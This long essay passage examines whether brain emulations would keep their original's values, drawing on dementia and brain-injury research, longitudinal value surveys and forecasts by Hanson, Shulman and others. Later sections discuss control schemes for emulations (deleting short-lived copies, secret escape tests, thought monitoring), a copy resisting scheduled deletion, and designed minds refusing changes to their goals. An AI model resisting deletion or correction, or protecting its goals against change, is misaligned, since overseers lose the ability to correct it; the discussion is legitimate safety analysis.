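Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia comes closer to the loss of a component. The disease damages the front of the brain, and an early symptom is loss of empathy. *Psychological and Cognitive Markers of Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* describes patients who say what they think without considering how relatives or colleagues will feel. They seem detached from their families in a way that goes beyond the withdrawal of depression.

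Researchers often measure this with the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a questionnaire with 28 statements that people rate from 1 to 5. Seven of the statements measure empathic concern, which is roughly feeling for someone who is suffering. Carr and Mendez (2018), in *Affective Empathy in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia*, screened 139 studies and found ten that met their criteria. Across all measures of emotional empathy, patients scored 0.98 standard deviations lower than healthy people. For empathic concern, the gap was 1.12 standard deviations. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the average patient has less empathic concern than about 87% of healthy people.

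That is a big difference, but the groups still overlap a good deal, so the typical patient has less concern for others but not necessarily none. The comparison is also slightly circular, because doctors diagnose the disease partly by loss of empathy, so the patients were bound to score low on it.

Patients often don't realise that they have changed, so researchers usually ask relatives to fill in the questionnaire. In *Neural substrates of socioemotional self-awareness in neurodegenerative disease*, relatives filled it in twice, once to describe the patient at the time and once to describe the patient before the illness. A wife who has lived with a cold and tactless husband for five years may remember him as warmer than he really was, or decide that he was always a bit like this.

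Low scores could also be a side effect of general mental decline, since someone who can't follow what is happening will not feel sorry for the victim. *Primary empathy deficits in frontotemporal dementia* tested this with 37 patients in the early or mild stages and 30 healthy people, who responded to scenes in which one person harmed another on purpose or by accident. The patients did worse on emotional, intellectual and moral aspects of empathy. Their problems with planning, reading emotions and inferring other people's thoughts seemed to explain the intellectual and moral deficits, but did not explain their reduced concern for the victim.

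This is fairly good evidence that concern for others can fail separately from the abilities that support it. The sample was small, though, so a modest relationship between concern and general ability could easily have gone unnoticed. The patients also had other deficits, so they were not cases of a single value missing from an otherwise intact mind.

Brain scans give some idea of where damage affects people's values. According to *Cognitive and Affective Perspective-Taking*, one study linked patients' overall empathy to shrinkage in the right subcallosal gyrus, a small area low in the frontal lobes, while another linked their ability to see another person's point of view to different regions. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* connects a weaker reluctance to harm people with shrinkage in the part of the brain just above the eyes. These are correlations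 in diseased brains, and a region whose loss disrupts a value may be only part of the circuit that produces it. Still, they suggest where a scan used for emulation would have to be especially accurate.

### The same injury in adults and children

Injuries are often more localised than dementia. Much of the research concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes that is involved in emotion. Researchers ask patients about dilemmas in which harming one person would help several others. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that patients with damage to this area are more likely than other people to approve of the harm. They also lack the usual emotional response before approving, as measured by changes in how well their skin conducts electricity.

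Damage elsewhere in the brain can shift moral judgement in the opposite direction. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave such dilemmas to patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure best known for its role in memory. These patients approved of the harm significantly less often than healthy people and showed more emotional arousal. Patients with either injury give answers that a philosopher might not call wrong, so their cases illustrate a change in the balance between two values better than the loss of one.

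Childhood injuries to the prefrontal area tend to do more harm than later ones. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes two adults, aged 20 and 23, with prefrontal injuries from early childhood. They lacked empathy and behaved amorally. The same review cites research in which earlier damage led to milder intellectual problems but more severe problems with social and moral reasoning. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* describes a patient who had injured his frontal lobe as a child. He was impulsive and disinhibited and did badly at work, but he did well on cognitive tests, particularly of verbal memory.

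These cases are the clearest evidence that intelligence can survive the loss of moral motivation, but they give little idea of how often this happens. Two patients are too few to give a reliable effect size, and doctors tend to write up striking cases. A child who recovers from a similar injury and grows up kind may never appear in a journal.

Nobody is sure why age makes a difference. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests that other parts of the brain may need this area to develop normally. Someone injured as an adult can also draw on decades of experience from before the injury.

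An emulation of an adult with a fault in this area would presumably resemble the adult patients more than the children, since its other regions would already have developed. That is somewhat reassuring, but the emulation would go on learning, perhaps for far longer than any patient has lived, and the childhood cases suggest that a brain needs this area to learn some values. *Prefrontal damage in childhood* also notes that early damage may become apparent only later, when the brain is more mature and social life demands more. An emulation could likewise pass its first tests and later fail in a situation that depended on the faulty area.

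### "The same person underneath"

People checking an emulation would probably ask its family whether it was still the same person. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied how relatives make that judgement about patients. They recruited 248 people, mostly spouses, through online support groups for three diseases: frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour; Alzheimer's disease, which mainly damages memory; and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly damages muscle control.

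| | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives who took part | 58 | 114 | 76 |
| Patient is still the same person underneath (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Illness impairs daily life (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

Frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's and ALS disrupted daily life to a similar extent, but differed greatly in whether the patient still seemed like the same person. On a combined score from four questions about this, frontotemporal dementia differed from ALS by 1.54 standard deviations and from Alzheimer's by 0.45.

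The relatives also rated how much the patient had changed on 15 moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, and 15 traits with little connection to morality, such as humour and creativity. Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how well each kind of change predicted the feeling that the patient was a different person, holding the others constant. An increase of one standard deviation in moral change predicted an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in that feeling, compared with 0.15 for language problems. Memory loss and change in the non-moral traits had no measurable effect.

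The memory result is less certain than that sounds. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimate for memory was 0.28, which just missed statistical significance and might have reached it with more participants. The study also questioned each relative only once, and the same relative supplied both ratings. Someone who feels that her husband has become a stranger may therefore judge him less loyal and less kind.

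If the finding is right, families would be good at noticing when an emulation had lost its compassion but might be poor at noticing other losses. The 15 non-moral traits include curiosity, adventurousness and love of novelty, which are close to the value that Yudkowsky's first imagined mind lacked. A relative could sincerely say that the emulation was the same person underneath, even though it no longer minded doing the same thing forever.

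### The same questions, years apart

These patients were studied because something went wrong, so they can't show how values change in ordinary life. To study that, psychologists ask large numbers of people how important various things are to them and repeat the questions years later. Most use Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values: universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence, conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction.

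Values can be stable in one sense and change in another. If everyone in a group rates security one point higher after ten years, the average has changed, but the people who cared most about security still do, which researchers call stable rank order. If half the group goes up a point and the other half goes down a point, the average stays the same, but the rank order may change a lot. Researchers can also check whether one person still puts her own values in the same order.

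Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times over eight years. The rank-order correlation averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four, where 1 would mean that nobody's rank changed. On average, power, caring for others, and preserving order and tradition became more important to participants, and achievement became less so. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, found highly stable priorities over three years in 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75. The exception was among women, for whom the stability of conservation values (security, conformity and tradition) peaked at age 50 and then declined.

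Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. The correlation between each person's ordering of nine values in 2008 and in 2020 averaged 0.61. It was lowest among the youngest generation, at 0.48, and highest among those born between 1946 and 1964, at 0.64. It was below 0.47 for a quarter of the participants, and one person's order almost exactly reversed.

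The rank-order correlation was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after 12. People's values can't have changed that much in the first year and then hardly at all in the next eleven, so a good part of the gap from a perfect correlation must come from inconsistent answers. If nobody's values really changed in the first year, the true correlation over 12 years would be about 0.44 ÷ 0.53, or 0.83. Some people's values probably did change that year, which would make 0.83 too high. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites a correlation of 0.75 between answers that people in another study gave six weeks apart. Using that figure to correct for inconsistency gives 0.59. The true correlation is probably between 0.59 and 0.83.

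The averages changed most among young adults. Leijen and colleagues estimate that the youngest generation's rating of stimulation fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale in 12 years, while its ratings of security and universalism rose. Hedonism, achievement and conformity did not change in any generation. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) reports two German studies, one of 1,209 peace activists over 18 years and one of 19,566 members of the general population over 26 years. All the values measured went on changing until about age 40. With age, people cared more about others and about order, and less about status and success.

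*The Structure of Value Change* found in four studies that when one value becomes more important to someone, the values that conflict with it tend to become less important. This looks like rebalancing rather than one component disappearing while the others stay the same.

### What a questionnaire can miss

Part of the pattern may come from the scoring. Leijen and colleagues, like many researchers in the field, subtract each person's average rating from all her ratings, so when one score rises, the others have to fall a little. This corrects for people who rate everything as very important, but it would also hide a uniform loss. If a woman came to care half as much about everything, her priorities would stay in the same order.

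Researchers also disagree about what the questions measure. Leijen's team and Smallenbroek and Stanciu used the same Dutch surveys, but Leijen's team counted "a world of beauty" as part of universalism, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu counted it as part of stimulation. Leijen's team kept only people who had answered all seven surveys, about 24% of the original group. Smallenbroek and Stanciu point out that people with strong social values may be more willing to stay in a survey for 12 years, which would bias the results. They instead used 10,860 people, who answered only about three times each on average. They too found that values change within individuals, mostly in the young, so the main result doesn't seem to depend on who dropped out.

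A more basic limitation is that the questionnaires record only what people say is important. A patient with frontotemporal dementia who is unaware of his condition might still rate being helpful as very important. The lists of values are also fixed in advance, so they can't show whether people keep values that nobody has thought to ask about.

### Do people know how much they will change?

Wyeth's confidence that his emulation would stay loyal to him rests mostly on introspection, which may be a poor guide. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) asked 2,717 visitors to the website of a French television show to rate the importance of ten of Schwartz's values. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years. The study compared the changes that people of one age predicted with the changes that people ten years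 older remembered. For example, it matched the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both describe the decade between 30 and 40.

At every age, people predicted less change than the older group remembered. The gap shrank with age but was still present among people over 50. The same was true of personality and tastes. In a smaller study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others said they would pay $80 to see the band they had liked best ten years ago.

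Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that Quoidbach and colleagues relied on memories of the past and had no data on how much their participants had actually changed. People might predict the future correctly and exaggerate how different they used to be. Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated this, and compared their personality results with those of 3,808 Americans who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the two tests was 0.52 (1 would mean no change). For the website visitors, the agreement of present personality with remembered personality was 0.51, and with predicted personality 0.65. People therefore seemed to remember their past personality accurately but underestimate how much they would change.

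This check is weaker than it looks. The Americans took their tests years apart, so both real change and inconsistent answers lowered their figure. The website visitors gave both sets of answers in one sitting, when it is easier to be consistent. Without the inconsistency, the Americans' figure would be higher than 0.52 and might be close to what people predicted. The check also covers only personality, so it doesn't measure how accurately people remember their old values. The results for tastes are harder to dismiss, because most people can remember whether they had a different best friend ten years ago.

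A better test would be to ask people to predict what their values will be in ten years, then survey the same people when the ten years have passed. Until someone does that, the illusion is plausible but not well established for values. Even the possibility is a reason to discount anyone's assurance that their emulation would keep wanting what they want now.

### From decades to centuries

Studies of this kind rarely span even 50 years. Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019), in *Sixteen going on sixty-six*, describe their study of 1,795 Americans as the first to track personality over 50 years using people's own reports at both the start and the end. It did not measure values. An emulation might experience centuries of life, and if it ran fast, this could take much less calendar time.

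The Dutch results can't simply be extended that far. If the true correlation over 12 years is 0.83 and change keeps accumulating at the same rate, the correlation over 120 years would be 0.83 to the tenth power, or about 0.16. With the lower estimate of 0.59, it would be practically zero. But change might slow down, as it seems to between youth and middle age. The values of Leijen's oldest participants were slightly less stable than those of the next younger generation, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

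Part of the stability may also come from people's circumstances. Smallenbroek and Stanciu draw on a theory that much of the change in adult values happens because people take on jobs, families and other social roles, and that committing to those roles keeps people consistent. An emulation might lose many of its roles on its first day. Everyone in these studies also kept the same ageing biological brain, which nobody could copy, speed up or deliberately edit.

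Ordinary change might do little harm even if it continued for a very long time. If the rank-order correlation fell to zero, a woman's priorities in 2008 would no longer help to predict how her later priorities compared with those of other Dutch people. She might then have the priorities of some other Dutch adult, which would be a disaster only if ordinary differences between people are disastrous. Damage to a small part of the brain may move a patient further from his old values than ordinary change would move her, if he stops caring whether other people suffer.

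## Forecasts of how an emulation's values would change

Nobody has run an emulation of a human brain, so there are no data on how an emulation's values would change over time. Forecasters have to reason from what engineers could do to such a mind and how it would live, and they cannot attach reliable odds to their conclusions.

According to the stability premise, an emulation that starts out wanting exactly what its original wants will keep those values. Wyeth, who otherwise trusts emulations, expects them to drift without countermeasures, and argues in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* that an emulation would have to keep studying its original just to go on understanding her goals. Part of the difficulty is that she changes too. After ten years, the emulation might still want what she wanted on the day of the scan, while she wants something else. To judge whether human values last,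 it is better to compare the emulation with the original as she was on the day of the scan.

### Life at a thousand times human speed

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson describes an economy of emulations, or "ems", whose lives differ from ours as much as ours differ from those of farmers and foragers. He expects ems to reject many values people now hold dear. This could happen without anyone tampering with them, because people adjust their values to how they live. For instance, an em with a recent backup has less reason to be cautious.

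In a 2014 chapter on the values of uploaded minds, Nicole Olson also treats uploading as a tipping point, at which minds may stop valuing whole classes of objects and start valuing new ones. Some of these changes would be harmless. An emulation that never gets hungry can stop caring about bread without losing anything that mattered for its own sake. If it also stopped caring about the company it used to have at dinner, it would come closer to losing a component of value.

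Hanson estimates that most ems would run at about a thousand times human speed, give or take a factor of four. At that rate, an em would live through a century in about five weeks. If the person it was copied from took an hour to answer a question, the em would experience a wait of almost six weeks. At ten thousand times human speed, which Wyeth thinks could drive an emulation insane, the wait would be nearly 14 months.

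The main danger of running an emulation very fast seems to be isolation. Hanson once argued that speed should do no harm by itself, since every part of the brain would speed up in proportion. Someone replied that a brain may learn to connect two events only if they happen within a certain interval, so a very fast mind might learn poorly from the slow world outside. Both problems shrink if many emulations run at the same speed in shared surroundings, and Wyeth thinks any competent scheme would avoid them. But the group's values could shift together, and biological people would be too slow to keep up with its discussions.

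### Does power corrupt, or reveal?

One participant in the 2010 LessWrong discussion found it odd to copy humans as a protection against bad rulers, when power so often corrupts them. The participant's view was that evolution has shaped our brains to gain power and exploit it. Roger Dearnaley's *3. Uploading* develops the point with the example of Stalin, whose human values did not make him good for the people he ruled. Dearnaley fears that even a very moral person with superhuman abilities could become an autocrat who micromanages everyone's lives. He considers uploading without well-aligned AI more dangerous than AI without uploading.

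He also rejects the hope that virtual palaces would keep virtual dictators content. They would still want admiration and security, and want other people to behave as they think right. A dictator who has made many enemies also can't safely retire.

History doesn't show how much power changes the values of people who hold it. People who badly want power are more likely to get it, and Dearnaley grants that autocrats may be a biased sample. A tyrant may have wanted the same things when he was a clerk. If so, a copy of the clerk could become a tyrant without any change in its values, and the mistake would be choosing him to copy. If power does change people, careful selection helps less, because nobody has held as much power as an emulation might.

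### Edits made for other reasons

An owner who can edit an emulation will often want it to work better. Shulman suggests that the owner could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, and use the best performers as the template for the next generation. The owner could also alter the software to imitate drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but thinks a few might raise productivity.

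Alterations meant to make an emulation more productive would change its values as a side effect, much as drugs for Parkinson's disease can lead to gambling. An alteration might make a copy work 5% faster by weakening its interest in its friends, and a test of output would measure only the gain. Hanson's forecast is milder, since he suspects that after an early burst of experiments, further tweaks to emulated minds would bring little benefit.

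Some owners would change an emulation's values on purpose. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that wants its emulation, Emma, to serve people reliably. When she starts to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, the company deletes the belief. It keeps adjusting her until she holds the approved values deeply and they feel authentic to her, so asking her whether they are really hers would not show whether the company had changed them.

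An emulation might want to edit the values of its own copies. Shulman gives the example of a woman who cares equally about two future copies of herself but about nobody else. If each copy looks after only itself, they may fight, which she would not want. She therefore has a selfish reason to make them care about each other.

### Making an evolved brain smarter

Chalmers expects that people who upload their minds will then enhance them to match the speed and capacity of other machines. A review of *Intelligence Unbound* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that uploading attracts interest partly because engineers could copy a design that already works without fully understanding it. Enhancement could undo much of emulation's appeal, because engineers would have to understand the design to improve it.

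Yudkowsky warned in 2009 that altering a brain in this way would be a race against madness. He argued that every part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so making one part stronger can upset the rest. His example is Williams syndrome, which is caused by a missing piece of chromosome 7. People with the syndrome are extremely sociable and often talk fluently, and as children they lack the normal fear of strangers, but most of their other abilities are impaired. Yudkowsky follows the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's explanation that the back of the cortex is smaller than usual but the front is not, so signals from the front have too much influence.

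If Deacon is right, altering the brain's proportions can change what someone fears and seeks out, without removing any motive directly. An engineer who enlarged an emulation's frontal cortex to make it cleverer might cause a similar shift. Deacon's explanation is only a hypothesis, though. One reader suggested that people with the syndrome talk well because they practise it, although this doesn't explain the missing fear.

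Yudkowsky also expects the risks to build up. A brain might tolerate one alteration but break down after the fifth, because each takes it further from the conditions it evolved to work in. The total risk would grow even if each alteration were equally risky. If each had a 1% chance of changing the emulation's values unnoticed, there would be a 63% chance of at least one such change after a hundred alterations.

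An emulation could find such changes hard to notice in itself. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay described taking an antidepressant that greatly improved their energy and mood but also made them stubborn and drew them into pointless arguments. They doubted that a less introspective person would have noticed the stubbornness.

Bostrom and Sandberg, in *The Wisdom of Nature*, likewise observe that interventions in complex evolved systems often fail or backfire when people understand the systems poorly. But evolution favored having more surviving children when food was scarce, and some improvements may not have evolved because they used too much energy or made babies' heads too big for birth. Neither limit applies to software, so there may be safe ways to raise an emulation's intelligence. But this gives no reason to think they would leave its values unchanged.

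A participant in the 2010 discussion thought it very hard to raise an upload's intelligence, even in small steps, without affecting its preferences, and doubted that anyone could do it without the kind of theory needed to build a safe AI. This is a serious objection to preferring emulations, because the problem of specifying values returns at the first major upgrade. A plain copy keeps its values even if nobody has identified them, but anyone upgrading it has to know which values to protect.

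Another participant saw a benefit in the same difficulty. If the brain is "spaghetti code", an emulation can't improve itself quickly, so people have more time to spot trouble. Wyeth suggests a less risky route, in which the emulation writes software tools that work for reasons it understands. These could add to its abilities without changing its values, just as a calculator makes a woman better at arithmetic without changing whom she loves. But he doubts that tools alone would let emulations keep up with other AI, so competition would push them towards the riskier changes.

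In *Embracing competitive developments*, Koene (2011) argues for emulation but expects some minds to learn to modify their own reward mechanisms. He warns that a mind without a fixed purpose based on innate drives can fall into nihilism. An emulation that could switch off any inconvenient desire might end up with no reason to keep the others.

### One person, many copies

Two copies of a woman start with the same values, then one spends ten years negotiating contracts while the other teaches. If their values drift equally far from hers in unrelated directions, they end up about 1.4 times as far from each other as from hers, like the ends of the two short sides of a right-angled triangle.

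If copies of an emulation drift in unrelated directions, the changes in their values partly cancel out. The average of a hundred such copies' values would be only about a tenth as far from the original person's as a typical copy's. A council of copies might therefore represent that person better than any one of them. Averaging would not help if the copies all drifted the same way because they had the same job or received the same faulty update.

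Selection could change a population's values even if no individual changed its own. Suppose one copy in a million has no interest in leisure, and copies like it multiply 10% faster than the rest in each round. After about 145 rounds, they would be half the population. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, reports that he expects selection to begin earlier. He expects perhaps a thousand originals, most of them among the most productive people alive, to produce clans of billions or trillions. Shulman adds that when wages barely cover the cost of computing, owners may have to adopt profitable alterations that risk insanity or changed values, because those who refuse can't pay for their hardware. He thinks only some form of global governance could stop this.

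### Growth that the person would endorse

Not all of these changes would be bad. Someone who reads widely and becomes kinder has changed her values, but most people would call that growth. Value drift means only the changes that the earlier self would not endorse.

An emulation's approval of a change in its values, after the change, wouldn't show that the change was good. One reader told Yudkowsky that people's goals change all the time and that they are usually happy about it, because the change is an improvement by their new goals. Another answered that someone who deleted their own intelligence wouldn't regret it either, and the same is true of someone who lost their empathy.

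Asking whether someone would approve of a change beforehand is a better test, but it can be too strict. A bigot might be appalled to learn that he will become tolerant. Hanson argues that human values have changed dramatically over history, mostly through competition, accident and new technology, and less through careful reflection. A comment on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* notes that earlier humans would not have endorsed this drift. If they could have vetoed it, we might still have their views on slavery.

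The fairest test of a change in values is whether the earlier self would accept it on reflection. We can only guess at this with living people, but someone could restart an emulation from before the change, give it the books and arguments that convinced the later version, and see whether it came to agree. If the later version stopped caring about strangers because of a software fault, no book would persuade the earlier version to do the same.

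A skilled propagandist could defeat this test by persuading both versions. The test is also weak for growth that comes from experience no book conveys, such as raising a child, because an earlier version that lived through it would be changed before giving its verdict. Still, the test is an advantage emulations have over living people, and it suggests a more reasonable form of the stability premise, in which values may change but only in ways that pass such a test.

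### Saved copies, earlier selves and limits on editing

Shulman's main safeguard is to run each copy only briefly. Engineers test one saved version thoroughly, with psychological examinations, staged situations and direct inspection of its software. They then start fresh copies of that version for each job and delete them before their values have time to diverge. This would prevent slow drift almost completely, but the copies would lose whatever they learned. For work that requires years of learning, engineers would have to save a new version, whose values may have changed along with its knowledge. Restarting from a saved version also doesn't help if that version was faulty from the beginning, as in the 2010 fear of an upload without a conscience.

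Earlier versions of an emulation could review later ones. They would be good at catching sudden changes, such as a loss of affection after an upgrade, because they know from experience what it is like to be that person. Slow change would be harder to catch. Suppose the emulation's values move one unit a year and a reviewer objects only to a difference of more than two. If each year's version reviews the next, no version objects, and after fifty years the values have moved fifty units. If the first version does every review, it objects in the third year. But it would also object to growth unless someone educated it first, and it might not understand what a much more intelligent successor was telling it.

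Limits on editing would prevent changes in values made by owners or caused by upgrades, but not changes caused by experience. An owner who obeys the limits may lose business to one who doesn't, so the limits need enforcement. Dearnaley would forbid or restrict speeding up and duplicating uploads, or allow such powers only to uploads that accept closer supervision and a loss of mental privacy. He wants the supervisor to be a well-aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload. But anyone who can build that AI already has a designed mind with good values, and a premise of the argument for emulations is that designers can't make one.

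Safeguards that keep emulations' values too stable are dangerous in another way. Shulman points out that billions of copies with identical, stable motives could staff a government and its police. They could indefinitely protect a liberal constitution or keep a dictatorship in power.

### What the safeguards would do to a person

If the emulation is a person, many of these precautions subject it to treatment that would be criminal if done to anyone else. Bradley and Saad use Emma's story to list ten ways a company could wrong an emulation while making it safe. Deleting copies of her may be killing. The company deceives her into believing she has escaped so that it can see how she behaves. It confines her, constantly monitors her thoughts, and limits her ability to improve herself. It also puts her through betrayal and bereavement to test whether her goals remain stable.

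Emma differs from the emulations discussed so far because her makers build her from averaged scans of thousands of people, then get her working by trial and error over millions of subjective years. An accurate copy of one person would avoid some of her early suffering, but would still be wronged by testing and resetting.

Emma's makers might plead self-defence, but Bradley and Saad answer that the makers knowingly created the danger themselves. They also don't think that giving Emma a pleasant life in between would settle the matter, because being generous to someone doesn't erase an injury. They claim that making such a mind safe ethically would be very hard, not that it would be impossible.

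Consent is the most promising answer. Shulman suggests choosing people who would willingly accept deletion as long as other copies carried on. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers believed or leaned towards believing that a person would survive if their body were destroyed and a machine built an identical copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person would die. Someone in the first group may regard deletion at the end of a working day as no worse than forgetting an evening. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) also cautions that current human norms will not always suit minds so different from ours.

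But a copy could withdraw its consent to being deleted at five o'clock. Its overseers might call this the drift in values that deletion was meant to prevent, though the copy might equally be a person who has changed their mind about dying. A rule that always overrides such objections would make the original consent irrevocable, which few legal systems would allow in a matter of life and death.

The precautions can also limit growth. Emma's makers give her an aversion to reflecting on her values, which would make her more predictable but prevent her from finding out what she would want on reflection. A commenter on Dearnaley's essay thought full access to an emulation's brain might let researchers align it much better than an artificial network. The commenter called this dystopian and would accept it only if human survival depended on it.

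### Would a designed mind keep its goals better?

A designed mind might be both motivated and able to keep its values the same. Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, a set of notes on a talk by Hanson, says that standard decision theory assumes beliefs should change with evidence but values are fixed. A mind built this way would judge any change to its goals by its current goals, so it would usually refuse the change. People often care about their present values too, but they also get curious, tired or lonely, and an emulation would inherit all of this.

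Yudkowsky imagined an AI with a clean, modular design that could upgrade itself a billion times and prove each upgrade correct. To keep the total risk of a changed goal near 1%, each upgrade could have at most about a one in a hundred billion chance of going wrong. One reader objected that no intelligent system can know how it would react to everything. Yudkowsky replied that limits on what anyone can prove about all possible programs don't prevent proofs about programs chosen because they are easy to understand. The reader accepted this for single components but doubted that proofs could cover the whole system's behaviour in an unpredictable world, a doubt that seems fair.

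Today's AI systems do not resemble that design. They are large networks that nobody fully understands, and training on a few thousand bad examples can turn a well-behaved model into one that recommends crime. But developers usually start every conversation from the same stored parameters, much as Shulman proposes to do with emulations, so the model's basic dispositions don't change until someone trains it again. If the model isn't conscious, restarting it this way also wrongs nobody. Bradley and Saad warn that future models may merit moral consideration, in which case the ethical problems would be much the same as for emulations.

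Both kinds of mind could also be stored. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a civilisation could preserve human minds as emulations and ask them about later choices, or preserve designed minds that would give mostly unambiguous answers. Designed minds would also face competition. Shulman (2010), in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, applies his reasoning about copying and selection to intelligent software in general.

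So the stability premise gives emulations no clear advantage, and over long periods it may favour designed minds. This helps only if the designed mind's goals were good to begin with, because a mind that protects its goals will also protect any mistakes in them. An emulation would probably start with better values than a designed mind but have more trouble keeping them.

Emulations therefore look most trustworthy in jobs they can finish before their values change much. Wyeth imagines people running their own emulations to do safety research a hundred times faster, while governments pause more dangerous kinds of AI. A participant in the 2010 discussion proposed that a world government of emulations could spend billions of subjective years designing a safe AI. At a hundred times human speed, a year of research would expose the emulations to a century of drift, which might be controlled using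 saved copies and earlier versions. Over billions of years, they could easily forget what they had wanted the AI to protect.
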